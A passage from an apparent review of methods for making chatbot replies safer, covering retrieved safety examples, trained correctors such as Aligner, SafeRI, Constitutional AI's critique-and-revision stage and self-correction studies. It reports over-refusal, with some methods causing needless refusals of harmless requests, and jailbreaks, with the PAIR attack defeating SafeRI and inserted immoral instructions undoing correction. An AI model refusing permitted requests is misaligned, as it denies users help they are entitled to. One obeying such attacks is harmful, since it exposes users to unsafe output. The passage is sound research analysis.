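A reasoning model may need examples less because it writes some of its own context. *RAPO* (2026) treats the safety judgements in a model's reasoning, such as a remark that the request is harmful, as a kind of in-context alignment. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) takes a similar view and lists Meade and colleagues' method as a forerunner. It also cites evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, which then influence the rest. Neither argument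 explains why outside examples would do harm, as they did with Qwen3-8B.

Written rules also have mixed results. According to *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), adding a long safety code to the prompt made Deepthought-8B, which reasons before answering, less harmful but made LLaMA models more harmful. The code also led models to focus on the hazards it listed and mishandle others. A pool of demonstrations could have the same weakness if, for example, it covers insults thoroughly but barely covers medical advice.

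#### Retrieval in related tasks

Retrieving examples has had mixed results in related tasks. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes a test of up to six retrieved examples on four models that do not reason at length. The models had to detect toxic text, not reply to it. Only GPT-4o improved at detection, and it needed at least three examples. All four became better at naming the group that a toxic text targets, and Llama 8B's score rose from 0.48 to 0.64 with one example. Examples may help more when a model has to learn a particular set of labels than when it has to recognise toxicity, which it has seen often in training.

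An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied eleven models that retrieve documents to help them answer questions. Retrieval sometimes made the models less safe, even when safe models were given harmless documents. Safety demonstrations differ from reference documents because they show the desired behaviour, but a developer still can't assume that a safe model will stay safe with safe examples in its prompt.

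None of these studies repeats the 2023 experiment on a current assistant by retrieving safe conversations and judging its replies to offensive remarks. The large gain on OPT may not carry over to newer models. Fixed examples have sometimes helped those models, but by less, and they have also caused needless refusals and made one reasoning model less safe.

Some researchers have kept the demonstrations but changed how the model uses them. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents SafeInfer, which uses safe demonstrations to add a "safety amplification vector", a list of numbers, to the model's internal calculations, then favours safer words as the model writes. SafeInfer requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

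Retrieved examples can also be used to repair unsafe text. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a rewriter for toxic sentences, built on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For each sentence to be rewritten, the prompt includes the three most similar toxic sentences from a collection, each with a neutral version. The developers also trained an adapter for the task, so the rewriter's performance doesn't show how well the examples would work without training.

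## Separate correction models for an unchanged chatbot

Correctors like those of SafeConv and TEMP learn from drafts paired with better versions. Other researchers have found different sources for the better versions and have tried correctors on longer answers from larger models.

### Learning to correct from a score

The cheapest source of better versions is the model's own output. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained correctors without any written corrections. They needed only a function that gives each text a score, such as a toxicity classifier. Despite the title, the corrector was a separate model from the *generator*, the fixed model that writes the draft. Their training method, self-corrective learning, is a loop:

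1. The generator writes several outputs for each training prompt, and the scoring function rates them. All of them go into a pool.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm pairs every output with every higher-scoring one. The worse output serves as the draft and the better one as the target.
3. The algorithm draws some of these pairs and trains the corrector to turn each draft into its target.
4. The corrector rewrites outputs from the pool. The new versions get scores and join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

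In step 3, the algorithm favours targets that improve on the draft a lot but still resemble it. For a draft y, the probability of drawing the target y′ is proportional to

exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′))

where v is the score, s measures how similar the two texts are, and the developer sets α and β. A higher α gives more weight to improvement and a higher β gives more weight to similarity.

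Suppose a user has lost a wallet again and the draft reply, "You're so stupid. Call your bank to block the cards", has a score of 0.2. The table shows three possible targets with invented scores.

| Possible target | Score | Similarity to draft | Chance if α = 5, β = 0 | Chance if α = 5, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're so careless. Call your bank to block the cards." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9% | 26% |
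| "Call your bank to block the cards." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% | 71% |
| "Do you want to talk about cats?" | 0.95 | 0.1 | 51% | 3% |

The corrector mostly learns to delete the insult and keep the advice, but without the similarity term it would learn to change the subject about half the time.

It is less clear how much this weighting matters. When Welleck and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, accuracy on maths problems fell by only one point. It fell by 16 points when they dropped the rule that the target must score higher than the draft. They didn't repeat these tests on toxic text, where keeping the target similar to the draft would matter most.

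#### The toxicity experiment

In the toxicity experiment, the generator was GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and the corrector was a second copy of it. Perspective API supplied the toxicity scores. In the test, the generator continued each of 10,000 harmless sentence openings 25 times, and the corrector rewrote every continuation up to three times.

Correction reduced the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 2.6%. Quark, a reinforcement learning method that changes the generator's weights, was the best of the alternatives at 3.5%. The corrected text was almost as fluent as the original and slightly less varied.

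The experiment used Perspective API scores both to train the corrector and to evaluate it, so it shows that the corrector learned to produce text that scores well on Perspective. Quark was also trained on a toxicity score, which makes it a fairer comparison than the methods that were not. But any harm that Perspective fails to detect can remain after correction, and Perspective did poorly on the subtler harms in DiaSafety. The algorithm can pair a draft that insults the user with a higher-scoring output that politely agrees with a harmful plan, which teaches the corrector to make harmful content polite.

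The same corrector worked on larger generators that were not used in its training. It reduced the toxicity rate from 38.3% to 2.7% for GPT-2 XL, from 18.2% to 2.5% for GPT-3, and from 27.5% to 2.3% for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that a developer can replace the chatbot without training a new corrector, at least for openly toxic text.

However, the final rates are nearly identical even though the generators started far apart, so the corrector may influence the final text more than the generator does. In one published example, the generator wrote that someone called Waters had described the Trump administration as idiots and clowns. The corrected version says that Waters dismissed the administration's support for a trade agreement. The generator had invented its quotation too, so the correction removed nothing true. But if a chatbot were summarising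 a real speech, the same kind of correction would replace a real quotation with a false one. Welleck and colleagues measured fluency and variety in this experiment, but not how much of the original meaning remained.

#### Right answers made wrong

Maths problems, unlike toxicity scores, can show whether a corrector damages good text, because each answer is either right or wrong. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector for short programs that solve word problems. They compared correcting every program with correcting only the wrong ones, though correcting only the wrong ones is not possible in real use.

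| Problem set | Right before correction | Right after correcting everything | Right after correcting only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Four arithmetic sets combined | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% |
| GSM (harder school problems) | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of problems on which the corrector changed a right answer to a wrong one. It did this to about a tenth of the initially right answers on the combined sets and about a third on the harder problems. Correction was still worthwhile because so many of the first answers were wrong. It would help less with a chatbot that is usually right or usually safe, because the corrector would have fewer bad answers to fix and more good ones to spoil.

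Much of this comes from the training pairs, in which every target scores higher than its draft, so they include no example where the best correction is no change. TEMP's rephraser has the same problem. A developer can either put a detector in front of the corrector, as TEMP does, or train the corrector to copy drafts that need no correction.

### Learning from corrected answers

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach. Each training example consists of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The corrector, also called Aligner, learns to write the corrected answer from the question and the original answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input, and the researchers say it requires changing one line of code. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

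Their case for a small corrector is that learning the difference between two answers is easier than learning to answer. A good reply to a medical question requires medical knowledge. If the chatbot has already supplied that knowledge, the corrector may only need to remove a rude remark or add a warning and copy the rest.

The argument is convincing for tone and obvious harm, but weaker when the fault is in the content. A corrector can't fix a dangerous dose unless it can identify the dose as dangerous. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner did not improve GPT-3.5's answers and made GPT-4's slightly worse. But it improved the answers of some other models, including the much larger Llama2-70B-Chat.

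Ji and colleagues first taught the correction model to copy, using a warm-up in which the "corrected" answer was identical to the original. In the main training data, they also left an answer unchanged if it already met their principles. The warm-up improved the final results, though they found it hard to determine how much of the data to use for it.

The trained corrector appears to vary how much it rewrites depending on the quality of the draft. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to correcting. When they strengthened or weakened this pattern, the corrector's output ranged from a plain copy to heavy rewriting. So the corrector has some ability to leave text alone, but the experiment doesn't show how often it does so when it should.

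#### How weak the supervision is

Open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 wrote the original answers, and GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators corrected them. This produced about 50,000 examples from 27,000 questions. Aligner's supervision is hardly weak, because it learns from complete safe answers, as SafeConv's BART rewriter does. The savings come mainly from having language models write many of these answers.

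Ji and colleagues call their method "weak-to-strong", but "weak" refers to the small corrector, not its training signal. Some of that signal came from GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, so when Aligner improves an answer from GPT-4, it is partly applying the way GPT-4 revises text when asked.

#### Harmlessness and helpfulness

The researchers applied the same correctors to eleven chatbots without retraining. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, and human annotators checked its comparisons. The reported percentages are net win rates, the share of answers that improved minus the share that got worse. A score of 27% could mean that 40% of answers improved, 13% got worse and the rest tied, but it does not mean that there were 27% fewer harmful answers.

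The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on two sets of questions designed to draw harmful answers.

| Chatbot | Harmless, BeaverTails | Helpful, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | Helpful, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | +18.6% | +28.0% | +16.3% |
| Claude 2 | +30.3% | +58.4% | +42.1% | +69.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0% | +34.9% | +70.7% | +38.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | +55.9% | +51.0% | +33.6% | −1.0% |
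| Llama2-7B-Chat | +7.4% | +19.9% | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +5.2% | +4.1% | −6.6% |
| Average of all eleven | +21.2% | +27.6% | +26.4% | +16.1% |

Harmlessness improved for every chatbot, with large gains for Alpaca, which had no safety training, and small gains for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had extensive safety training. Helpfulness usually improved too, partly because Aligner added information to refusals and overcautious answers.

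The abstract gives average gains of 68.9% in helpfulness, measured on emotional conversations and dialogue summaries, and 23.8% in harmlessness, measured on the harmful questions in the table. The average gain in helpfulness on those harmful questions was 21.9%.

Aligner made three chatbots' answers on HarmfulQA slightly less helpful on balance. These net losses understate how many answers got worse, because improved answers offset some of the damage. Aligner also processes every answer, with no detector to exclude those that were already good. The judge was told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so some of the loss may be dangerous detail that Aligner was right to remove.

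Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with retraining more directly on Alpaca-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on the corrected answers and ran Aligner on the output of the original. The two methods were almost equal on harmlessness, with a net difference of 0.4%, but Aligner's answers were more helpful by 23.1%. This supports the claim that correcting a draft is easier than relearning the whole answer, though only for one weak chatbot.

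Rewriting a whole answer also gives the corrector many chances to change a good sentence. *Stream Aligner* (2025) presents a corrector that works one sentence at a time, using the question and the preceding text. It copies good sentences and rewrites bad ones. This suits a long answer with a single bad sentence, but not an answer whose sentences are harmless individually and together describe a dangerous plan.

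### One corrector for each kind of harm

A general corrector has to identify what is wrong with a reply before it can fix it, so specifying the problem can help. In a variant of their toxicity experiment, Welleck and colleagues specified which attribute the corrector should reduce, such as profanity, and the toxicity rate fell from 2.6% to 2.0%.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) build a system around this idea in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*. The system has six correctors, for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and harm in general. A *router* checks the finished reply and either leaves it alone or sends it to one corrector. The corrector receives the user's message, the reply and a definition of the harm it handles. It is instructed to return a corrected message, or an empty string if the reply does not contain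 that harm, so a safe reply that the router flagged by mistake may still be left unchanged.

The router and the correctors are adapters on top of the chatbot, not separate models. The chatbot in these experiments was IBM's Granite 3.3 with 2 or 8 billion parameters. A developer can add a corrector for a new kind of harm by training one more adapter and retraining the router. But developers can't use the system with a closed model unless the model's provider offers it.

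#### Training data from existing answers

Campbell and colleagues took their training data from three existing datasets that contain both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. They used a safe answer as the "correction" of an unsafe one, so nobody had to write new corrections. This produced 17,057 training examples from BeaverTails, 22,349 from SafeRLHF and 46,549 from HarmfulQA. They used IBM's Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, to label the kind of harm.

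This is much closer to weak supervision than Aligner's training is, but as with TEMP's pseudo-labels, the corrector may learn to replace answers more than to edit them. In one example, a user asks for help with a psychology question. The unsafe answer starts to explain how to manipulate someone, and the correction only offers to help and asks what the user wants to know.

The method also pairs every unsafe answer with a full safe one, so it is unclear where the correctors would learn to return an empty string.

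#### Results by kind of harm

Two language models judged whether each corrected reply was better than the harmful original on the relevant harm. The table shows how often each judge preferred the correction on SafeRLHF, with Granite 2B. The first number in each cell comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and the second from a 24-billion-parameter judge.

| Kind of harm | Granite with a prompt only | One trained corrector | Full system with router |
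|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100% / 99% | 99% / 97% | 99% / 96% |
| Profanity | 100% / 88% | 100% / 85% | 91% / 86% |
| Sexual content | 93% / 79% | 93% / 83% | 76% / 79% |
| Social bias | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 93% / 94% |
| Violence | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 95% / 95% |

Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the trained correctors barely improved on an untrained Granite model given a prompt. The full system usually did worse than either. It used the same correctors with their weights frozen, so the router's mistakes are the likely cause. The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three datasets, which is good for choosing among several kinds of harm, but it still sent many replies to the wrong corrector or to none.

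Sexual content was the hardest category. On BeaverTails, the full system with Granite 8B won 49% of comparisons according to one judge and 56% according to the other.

High win rates are also easy to achieve here, because the original reply is harmful and the judge assesses only one kind of harm. A bland refusal would win most of these comparisons. Campbell and colleagues note that their measure could fail to capture whether a correction is still relevant to the user's message. They don't report how often the system alters a safe reply, which a developer would most need to know before turning it on for every conversation.

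Sending each reply to a single corrector can also leave some harms uncorrected. Suppose a reply explains how to cheat an elderly relative out of money and swears throughout. If the router chooses the profanity corrector, it could remove the swearing but keep the plan. The researchers list replies with several harms as a limitation and suggest that future versions combine correctors.

#### Added delay

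The adapters use activated LoRA, which affects only the text after a special marker, so they can reuse the calculations the chatbot made while writing the draft. With an ordinary adapter, the model has to process the whole conversation again before it can route a reply, and once more before it can correct one.

In five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card, the wait before an adapter began its output grew with the conversation for ordinary adapters but stayed constant for activated ones. Campbell and colleagues expect their system to be 7 to 20 times faster than one with ordinary adapters, based on earlier work on activated LoRA. They did not measure how much delay their system adds compared with a chatbot that has no correction. Users would still have to wait for the chatbot to finish its draft and for the corrector to write a new reply.

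### Correcting course in the middle of a reply

A system can avoid that wait by intervening while the chatbot is still writing. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Because it acts before the reply is complete, it is closer to steering than to repair.

SafeRI adds a very small detector and an adapter to the chatbot. Before each token, the detector uses the chatbot's internal state to estimate the probability that the reply is about to become unsafe. If the probability exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on from the following token and stays on for eight tokens. The count restarts each time the probability exceeds 0.8 again. When the count ends, the adapter switches off and the chatbot continues with its original weights.

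For training, Ma and colleagues took unsafe answers from an existing dataset and cut each one off just before it became risky. A stronger model then wrote a change of direction, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation. The detector learned to recognise the turning point, and the adapter learned to write what comes next. SafeRI, like Aligner, therefore depends on safe text from a stronger model. It can't take back words the chatbot has already written, so a user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the change of direction.

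The experiments provide the best available evidence on the harm of needless intervention because they compare SafeRI with the same adapter left on all the time. XSTest, one of the five safety tests, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, so its score falls when a chatbot refuses too often. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Chatbot | Setting | Average of safety tests | XSTest | General ability |
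|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unchanged | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| | SafeRI | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
| | Adapter always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Unchanged | 83.49 | 89.56 | 59.45 |
| | SafeRI | 84.27 | 85.50 | 58.93 |
| | Adapter always on | 85.64 | 81.10 | 54.84 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI achieved about four-fifths of the always-on adapter's safety gain and lost 0.2 points of general ability, compared with the adapter's 7.4. But for Llama, SafeRI improved safety by less than a point, and its XSTest score fell by four points, probably because it refused more harmless requests.

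The averages also hide some changes that are large for an adapter that should stay off during harmless tasks. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on one test of general ability rose by nine points and the score on another fell by almost five.

#### Dependence on the detector

SafeRI's success depends heavily on the threshold at which the detector gives a warning. At 0.8, Qwen3.5-9B's average score on five tests rose by 1.46 points. At 0.7, the adapter switched on more often and the gain became a loss of 0.45 points. Ma and colleagues chose 0.8 using tests that also appear in their main results, so a developer with different conversations may need another threshold and may see a smaller benefit.

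A test of the detector alone used pairs of answer openings, one safe and one unsafe, written for the same prompts. The detector caught 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its warnings were correct. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, these figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of the safe ones.

That rate would be a problem in ordinary use, where most replies are safe. If 3% of replies were unsafe, as with SafeConv's chatbots, about four in five warnings would be false. The real share may be lower, because small talk may set off fewer warnings than the safe openings in this test, which were refusals or redirections of risky-looking requests. On two safety benchmarks, only 4% to 8% of the adapter's first activations were false alarms, but most of their requests were risky by design.

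The detector also slows the chatbot down. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per reply, 19% longer than the unchanged chatbot's 7.5 seconds. The reported speeds imply that SafeRI's replies were about a quarter shorter than the unchanged chatbot's, so the slowdown per token was greater than 19%. The always-on adapter took only 5.0 seconds because it tended to give short refusals.

SafeRI offers little protection against a determined attacker. When Ma and colleagues used PAIR, an automated attack on safety training, about a fifth of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and about a quarter within ten attempts, with or without SafeRI.

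## Prompting a model to criticise and rewrite its own reply

A chatbot that follows instructions well can correct its own replies without the training that a separate corrector needs. After the model replies, the developer's software prompts it to identify what is harmful in the reply, then prompts it to write a better version, and sends only the final version to the user.

Suppose a user writes that a 61-year-old colleague can't work the new booking software. The model replies, "People that age never get the hang of computers. Send him the supplier's ten-minute video, or just do his bookings yourself." The system then adds a *critique request*, which asks the model to point out anything harmful or biased in this reply. The model writes that the first sentence repeats a stereotype about older people, and that taking over the man's work assumes he can't learn. The system then adds a *revision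 request*, which asks for a version without the harmful content. The model writes, "New software takes some people longer. Send him the supplier's ten-minute video and offer to go through it with him." The system replaces the first reply with this one and can start another round with a different request.

### The first stage of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the main example of this procedure in *Constitutional AI*, where it is the first stage of a training method from Anthropic. They started with chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters, trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They sent them messages designed to draw out harmful replies, and the first replies usually were harmful.

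The researchers wrote 16 principles, each consisting of a critique request and a matching revision request. They describe their selection as fairly ad hoc. Many of the principles cover harm in general, while others cover misogyny, help with crimes, suitability for young children, or whether the reply sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. The software drew one principle at random for every round.

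Some of the prompts push the model to find fault, such as a request for the strongest argument that the reply was harmful. This makes sense when most first replies are harmful, but it could lead the model to invent problems in ordinary use, where most are safe.

The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. To prevent this, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, all in the same format. These examples show the model how to correct a reply and are the same for every user, unlike the safety demonstrations that Meade and colleagues retrieved for each conversation. In two of them, the original reply is already good and the revision repeats it word for word. These two examples show the model that it can leave a reply alone, which the training pairs for TEMP's rephraser did not show.

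#### Harmlessness and helpfulness over four revisions

The researchers scored the replies with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would choose. Scores for harmlessness, and for harmlessness and helpfulness combined, rose with each revision, but scores for helpfulness alone fell.

The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the test messages were designed to draw out harmful replies. A reply that refuses to explain shoplifting is less helpful to someone who wants to shoplift, so some of the loss is intended. The test contained no ordinary requests, so it can't show whether revision also removes good advice from harmless answers.

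Bai and colleagues also read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harm, while later ones made minor improvements. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model suggests small items such as gum and batteries. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. In its second critique, the model calls this reply perfect but still rewords it slightly. In its fourth, it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision no longer mentions the law. Nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child, so this objection probably came from the principle about children.

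Later rounds can therefore replace one acceptable reply with another, depending on which principle the software draws. The rising scores are weak evidence against this, because the researchers warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores. They also found that using more principles made the revisions more varied but did not raise the harmlessness scores.

#### Whether the critique helps

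To see if the critique was necessary, the researchers skipped it and asked for a revision directly. Small models got better harmlessness scores with a critique. Large models scored about the same either way, or at most slightly better with a critique. The revision request already lists what to remove, such as racist or dangerous content, and a large model may not need more than that.

The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Even the worked examples include a critique that mistakenly says arson "should be condoned". The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. However, if a wrong critique can precede a good revision, a developer can't rely on the critique to explain what the model changed or why.

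#### From revisions to training data

Bai and colleagues used critique and revision to produce training data, not as the final safeguard. For each of 182,831 conversation openings, the model revised its reply four times, which gave about 731,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of the openings, and a language model had generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on revisions from all four rounds, together with about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers.

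Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than the helpful-only chatbot, but more harmful than a chatbot trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either. A second stage of training, using reinforcement learning on a model's comparisons of replies, then made it much less harmful. The crowdworkers rated trained chatbots, so their ratings don't measure how well a chatbot would do if it revised each reply before sending it.

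Critiquing and revising replies in a live system would also make it slower. One round requires the model to write three texts instead of one, and four rounds require nine, with the worked examples in the prompt each time. If the model is trained on the revisions instead, most of this computation happens before release. This training also needs little human labelling. People wrote only the principles and worked examples for the revision step, although the starting chatbot had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

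### Moral self-correction

Two months later, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, published *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They steered the models by putting an instruction before the answer. Despite the paper's title, the models did not rewrite anything. The study is relevant here because it tests whether a model can apply a general idea such as "unbiased" without a definition or an outside judge.

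They tested chatbots with 810 million to 175 billion parameters under three main conditions. The model received a question alone, the question with a request to avoid bias, or the question and request followed by a prompt to reason about how to avoid bias before answering.

The largest experiment used BBQ, the bias test on which Goal Prioritization later lowered several models' accuracy. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the description. Without an instruction, the bias score of the larger models rose to about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every definite answer follows the stereotype. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction reduced the score by about 43%, and adding the reasoning step reduced it by about 84%.

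In another test, the model chose pronouns for people in 60 occupations. Without an instruction, its use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job. With the instruction and reasoning, the correlation for the largest model fell almost to 0, mostly because it chose neutral pronouns. When the researchers instead asked it to match the employment statistics, the correlation rose almost to 1. The model could follow either idea of fairness, so whoever wrote the instruction chose between them.

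In the last test, the model had to say whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varied. The 175-billion-parameter model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. With the instruction alone, the gap also depended on how much the model had been trained on human feedback, going from 15 points against Black students after little training to 10 points in their favour after much more. A developer who adds such an instruction would have to measure the result for each version of the model.

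Ganguli and colleagues conclude that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. The pronoun test supports this best, because models of every size showed the bias but the instruction reduced it only in those with at least 22 billion parameters. On BBQ, smaller models had bias scores near 0 without any instruction, so there was little for them to correct. In the admissions test, the instruction made little difference in models below 52 billion parameters.

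Later researchers disagreed about what the effect means. The title of *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the size threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not sensitive to moral differences and use outside feedback poorly when they correct themselves.

### Correction without outside feedback

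The most direct challenge to self-correction was *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on reasoning. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and answered again. The paper calls this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is right.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. In the last column, the software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model got it right.

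| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |

When the models revised their answers without outside help, the answers got worse. The models could sometimes fix a mistake, as the last column shows, but they couldn't identify which answers needed fixing. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Welleck and colleagues' trained maths corrector also made some right answers wrong, but it corrected many more wrong ones.

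All these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the losses is only of historical interest, but the researchers' point about fair comparison still applies. In one task from earlier work, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. Self-correction raised the share of words it used from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the original prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. When Huang and colleagues made this requirement clear in the prompt, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered the share to 75.1%.

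The Constitutional AI experiment has a similar gap. The first prompt did not contain the principles, so only the critique and revision requests told the model to avoid racist or dangerous content. Bai and colleagues compared revision with and without a critique, but didn't compare either with a first reply written under the same principle. Steering the first reply this way might have achieved some of the improvement while generating a third as much text. Ganguli and colleagues found that an instruction given in advance can have a large effect on bias, at least in large models.

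#### Why safety may be easier, and where it isn't

Huang and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning. They suggest that self-correction can work for safety because a model can often judge whether a reply is inappropriate, even when it can't find an error in its own reasoning. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence for this. On 438 comparisons of replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their larger models came close to a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

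A model can find an insult in its own reply more easily than a wrong step in a calculation. The insult is visible in the text, and the model's training data contains many examples of people objecting to similar ones. To find the wrong step, the model usually has to redo the calculation with the same abilities that produced the mistake. Needless changes also do less harm when the model is removing insults. Rewriting a polite reply as another polite reply leaves its safety score the same, whereas almost any change to a correct number makes it wrong.

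This explanation applies to rude or prejudiced wording, but much less to harmful advice. Suppose a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks what to take for a sore back, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can be risky with some of these medicines, but no word in the reply is offensive. A model that doesn't know about the risk can't find it by criticising the reply, and a second or third round doesn't add the missing knowledge.

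The model may also know about the risk and still overlook it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct their own errors even when they have the knowledge to do so, although its tests use maths and logic instead of harmful content. Asking specifically about drug interactions in the critique request might help in such a case. None of the 16 principles mentions medicine, though several cover danger in general.

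A revision can make a reply more cautious without identifying the error. In a physics example from Constitutional AI, the revision removes the details that the critique marks as doubtful or states them more vaguely. In the medical case, the model could tell the user to ask a pharmacist, even if it doesn't know why. But if the model can't tell which advice is risky, it will have to add the same warning to good advice too.

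Outside feedback can supply the missing information. For example, software could look up both medicines in a database of interactions and add the result to the revision request. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback when it is available, and cite work in which models fixed their programs after seeing the results of running them. Most conversations have no equally dependable test for safety, and a toxicity classifier would also miss the problem with ibuprofen.

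### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on toxicity support the idea that models can correct offensive wording without outside help. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the correction instruction for up to ten rounds. They mainly used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it no classifier scores or other outside signal. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. On tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, performance peaked in the first round and stayed there.

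In the first round, the model received the instruction with the original question, before it had written anything. The immediate gains on the bias test therefore came from steering, as in the 2023 experiments. The later gains on toxic text are better evidence that rewriting helps. The text may still be unsafe when the gains level off, because a model also stops changing a reply when it no longer recognises what is wrong with it.

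Liu and colleagues also measured how closely Zephyr's internal activity matched a pattern associated with non-toxic text. Moral instructions moved the activity towards this pattern and kept it there. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity immediately became more toxic, even after rounds of moral instructions. The correction therefore lasts only as long as the moral instructions do, which is a risk if a hostile user can add their own instructions.

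Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, combine self-correction with training. They chose four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters because these models were good at recognising toxic text. Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), begins by having each model write freely and mark the toxic expressions in its own output. The 50 or so most frequent ones become its *signal list*. The method then works as follows:

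1. As the model writes, the software checks each new word against the signal list.
2. If a word is on the list, the same model judges whether the sentence is toxic.
3. If it is, the model rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version.

The short list saves computing power because the model judges its text only when a listed word appears. Fine-tuning on pairs of original and rewritten sentences then teaches the model to prefer the rewritten ones.

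The correction loop uses no outside classifier or human labels, although the researchers first used labelled data to choose models that could detect toxicity. They scored the results with Perspective API and classed a text as toxic if its score was above 50%. Only 0.00% to 0.02% of the rewrites counted as toxic. This figure excludes toxic sentences that the model did not rewrite because they contained no listed word or because the model classified them as harmless.

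After fine-tuning, the models no longer needed to criticise and rewrite their replies. When they continued 4,000 new prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly subtle toxicity, the share of toxic outputs fell from 34–40% to 8–22%. Fine-tuning on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human-written replacements, left 16–34% of outputs toxic.

CMD, an earlier method, also builds training pairs, but it depends on Perspective scores and a separate model to find the toxic words, whereas SRD uses the model's own judgement. With the same 6,000 prompts and the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CMD reduced toxic outputs from 26.8% to 14.4%, and SRD reduced them to 11.4%. For toxic wording, the model's own judgement was at least as useful as the outside score, though other differences between the methods may explain the three-point gap.

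The training did not reduce the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Its effect on the quality of their writing is less clear. Zhang, Jiang and Zou argue that quality stayed high, citing an average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) below 5. But perplexity more than doubled for two of the four models, for example from 2.11 to 4.82 for Qwen2.5. SRD also replaces whole sentences rather than just the toxic words, so its rewrites were less similar to the originals, at 0.79 compared with 0.93 for ParaDetox.

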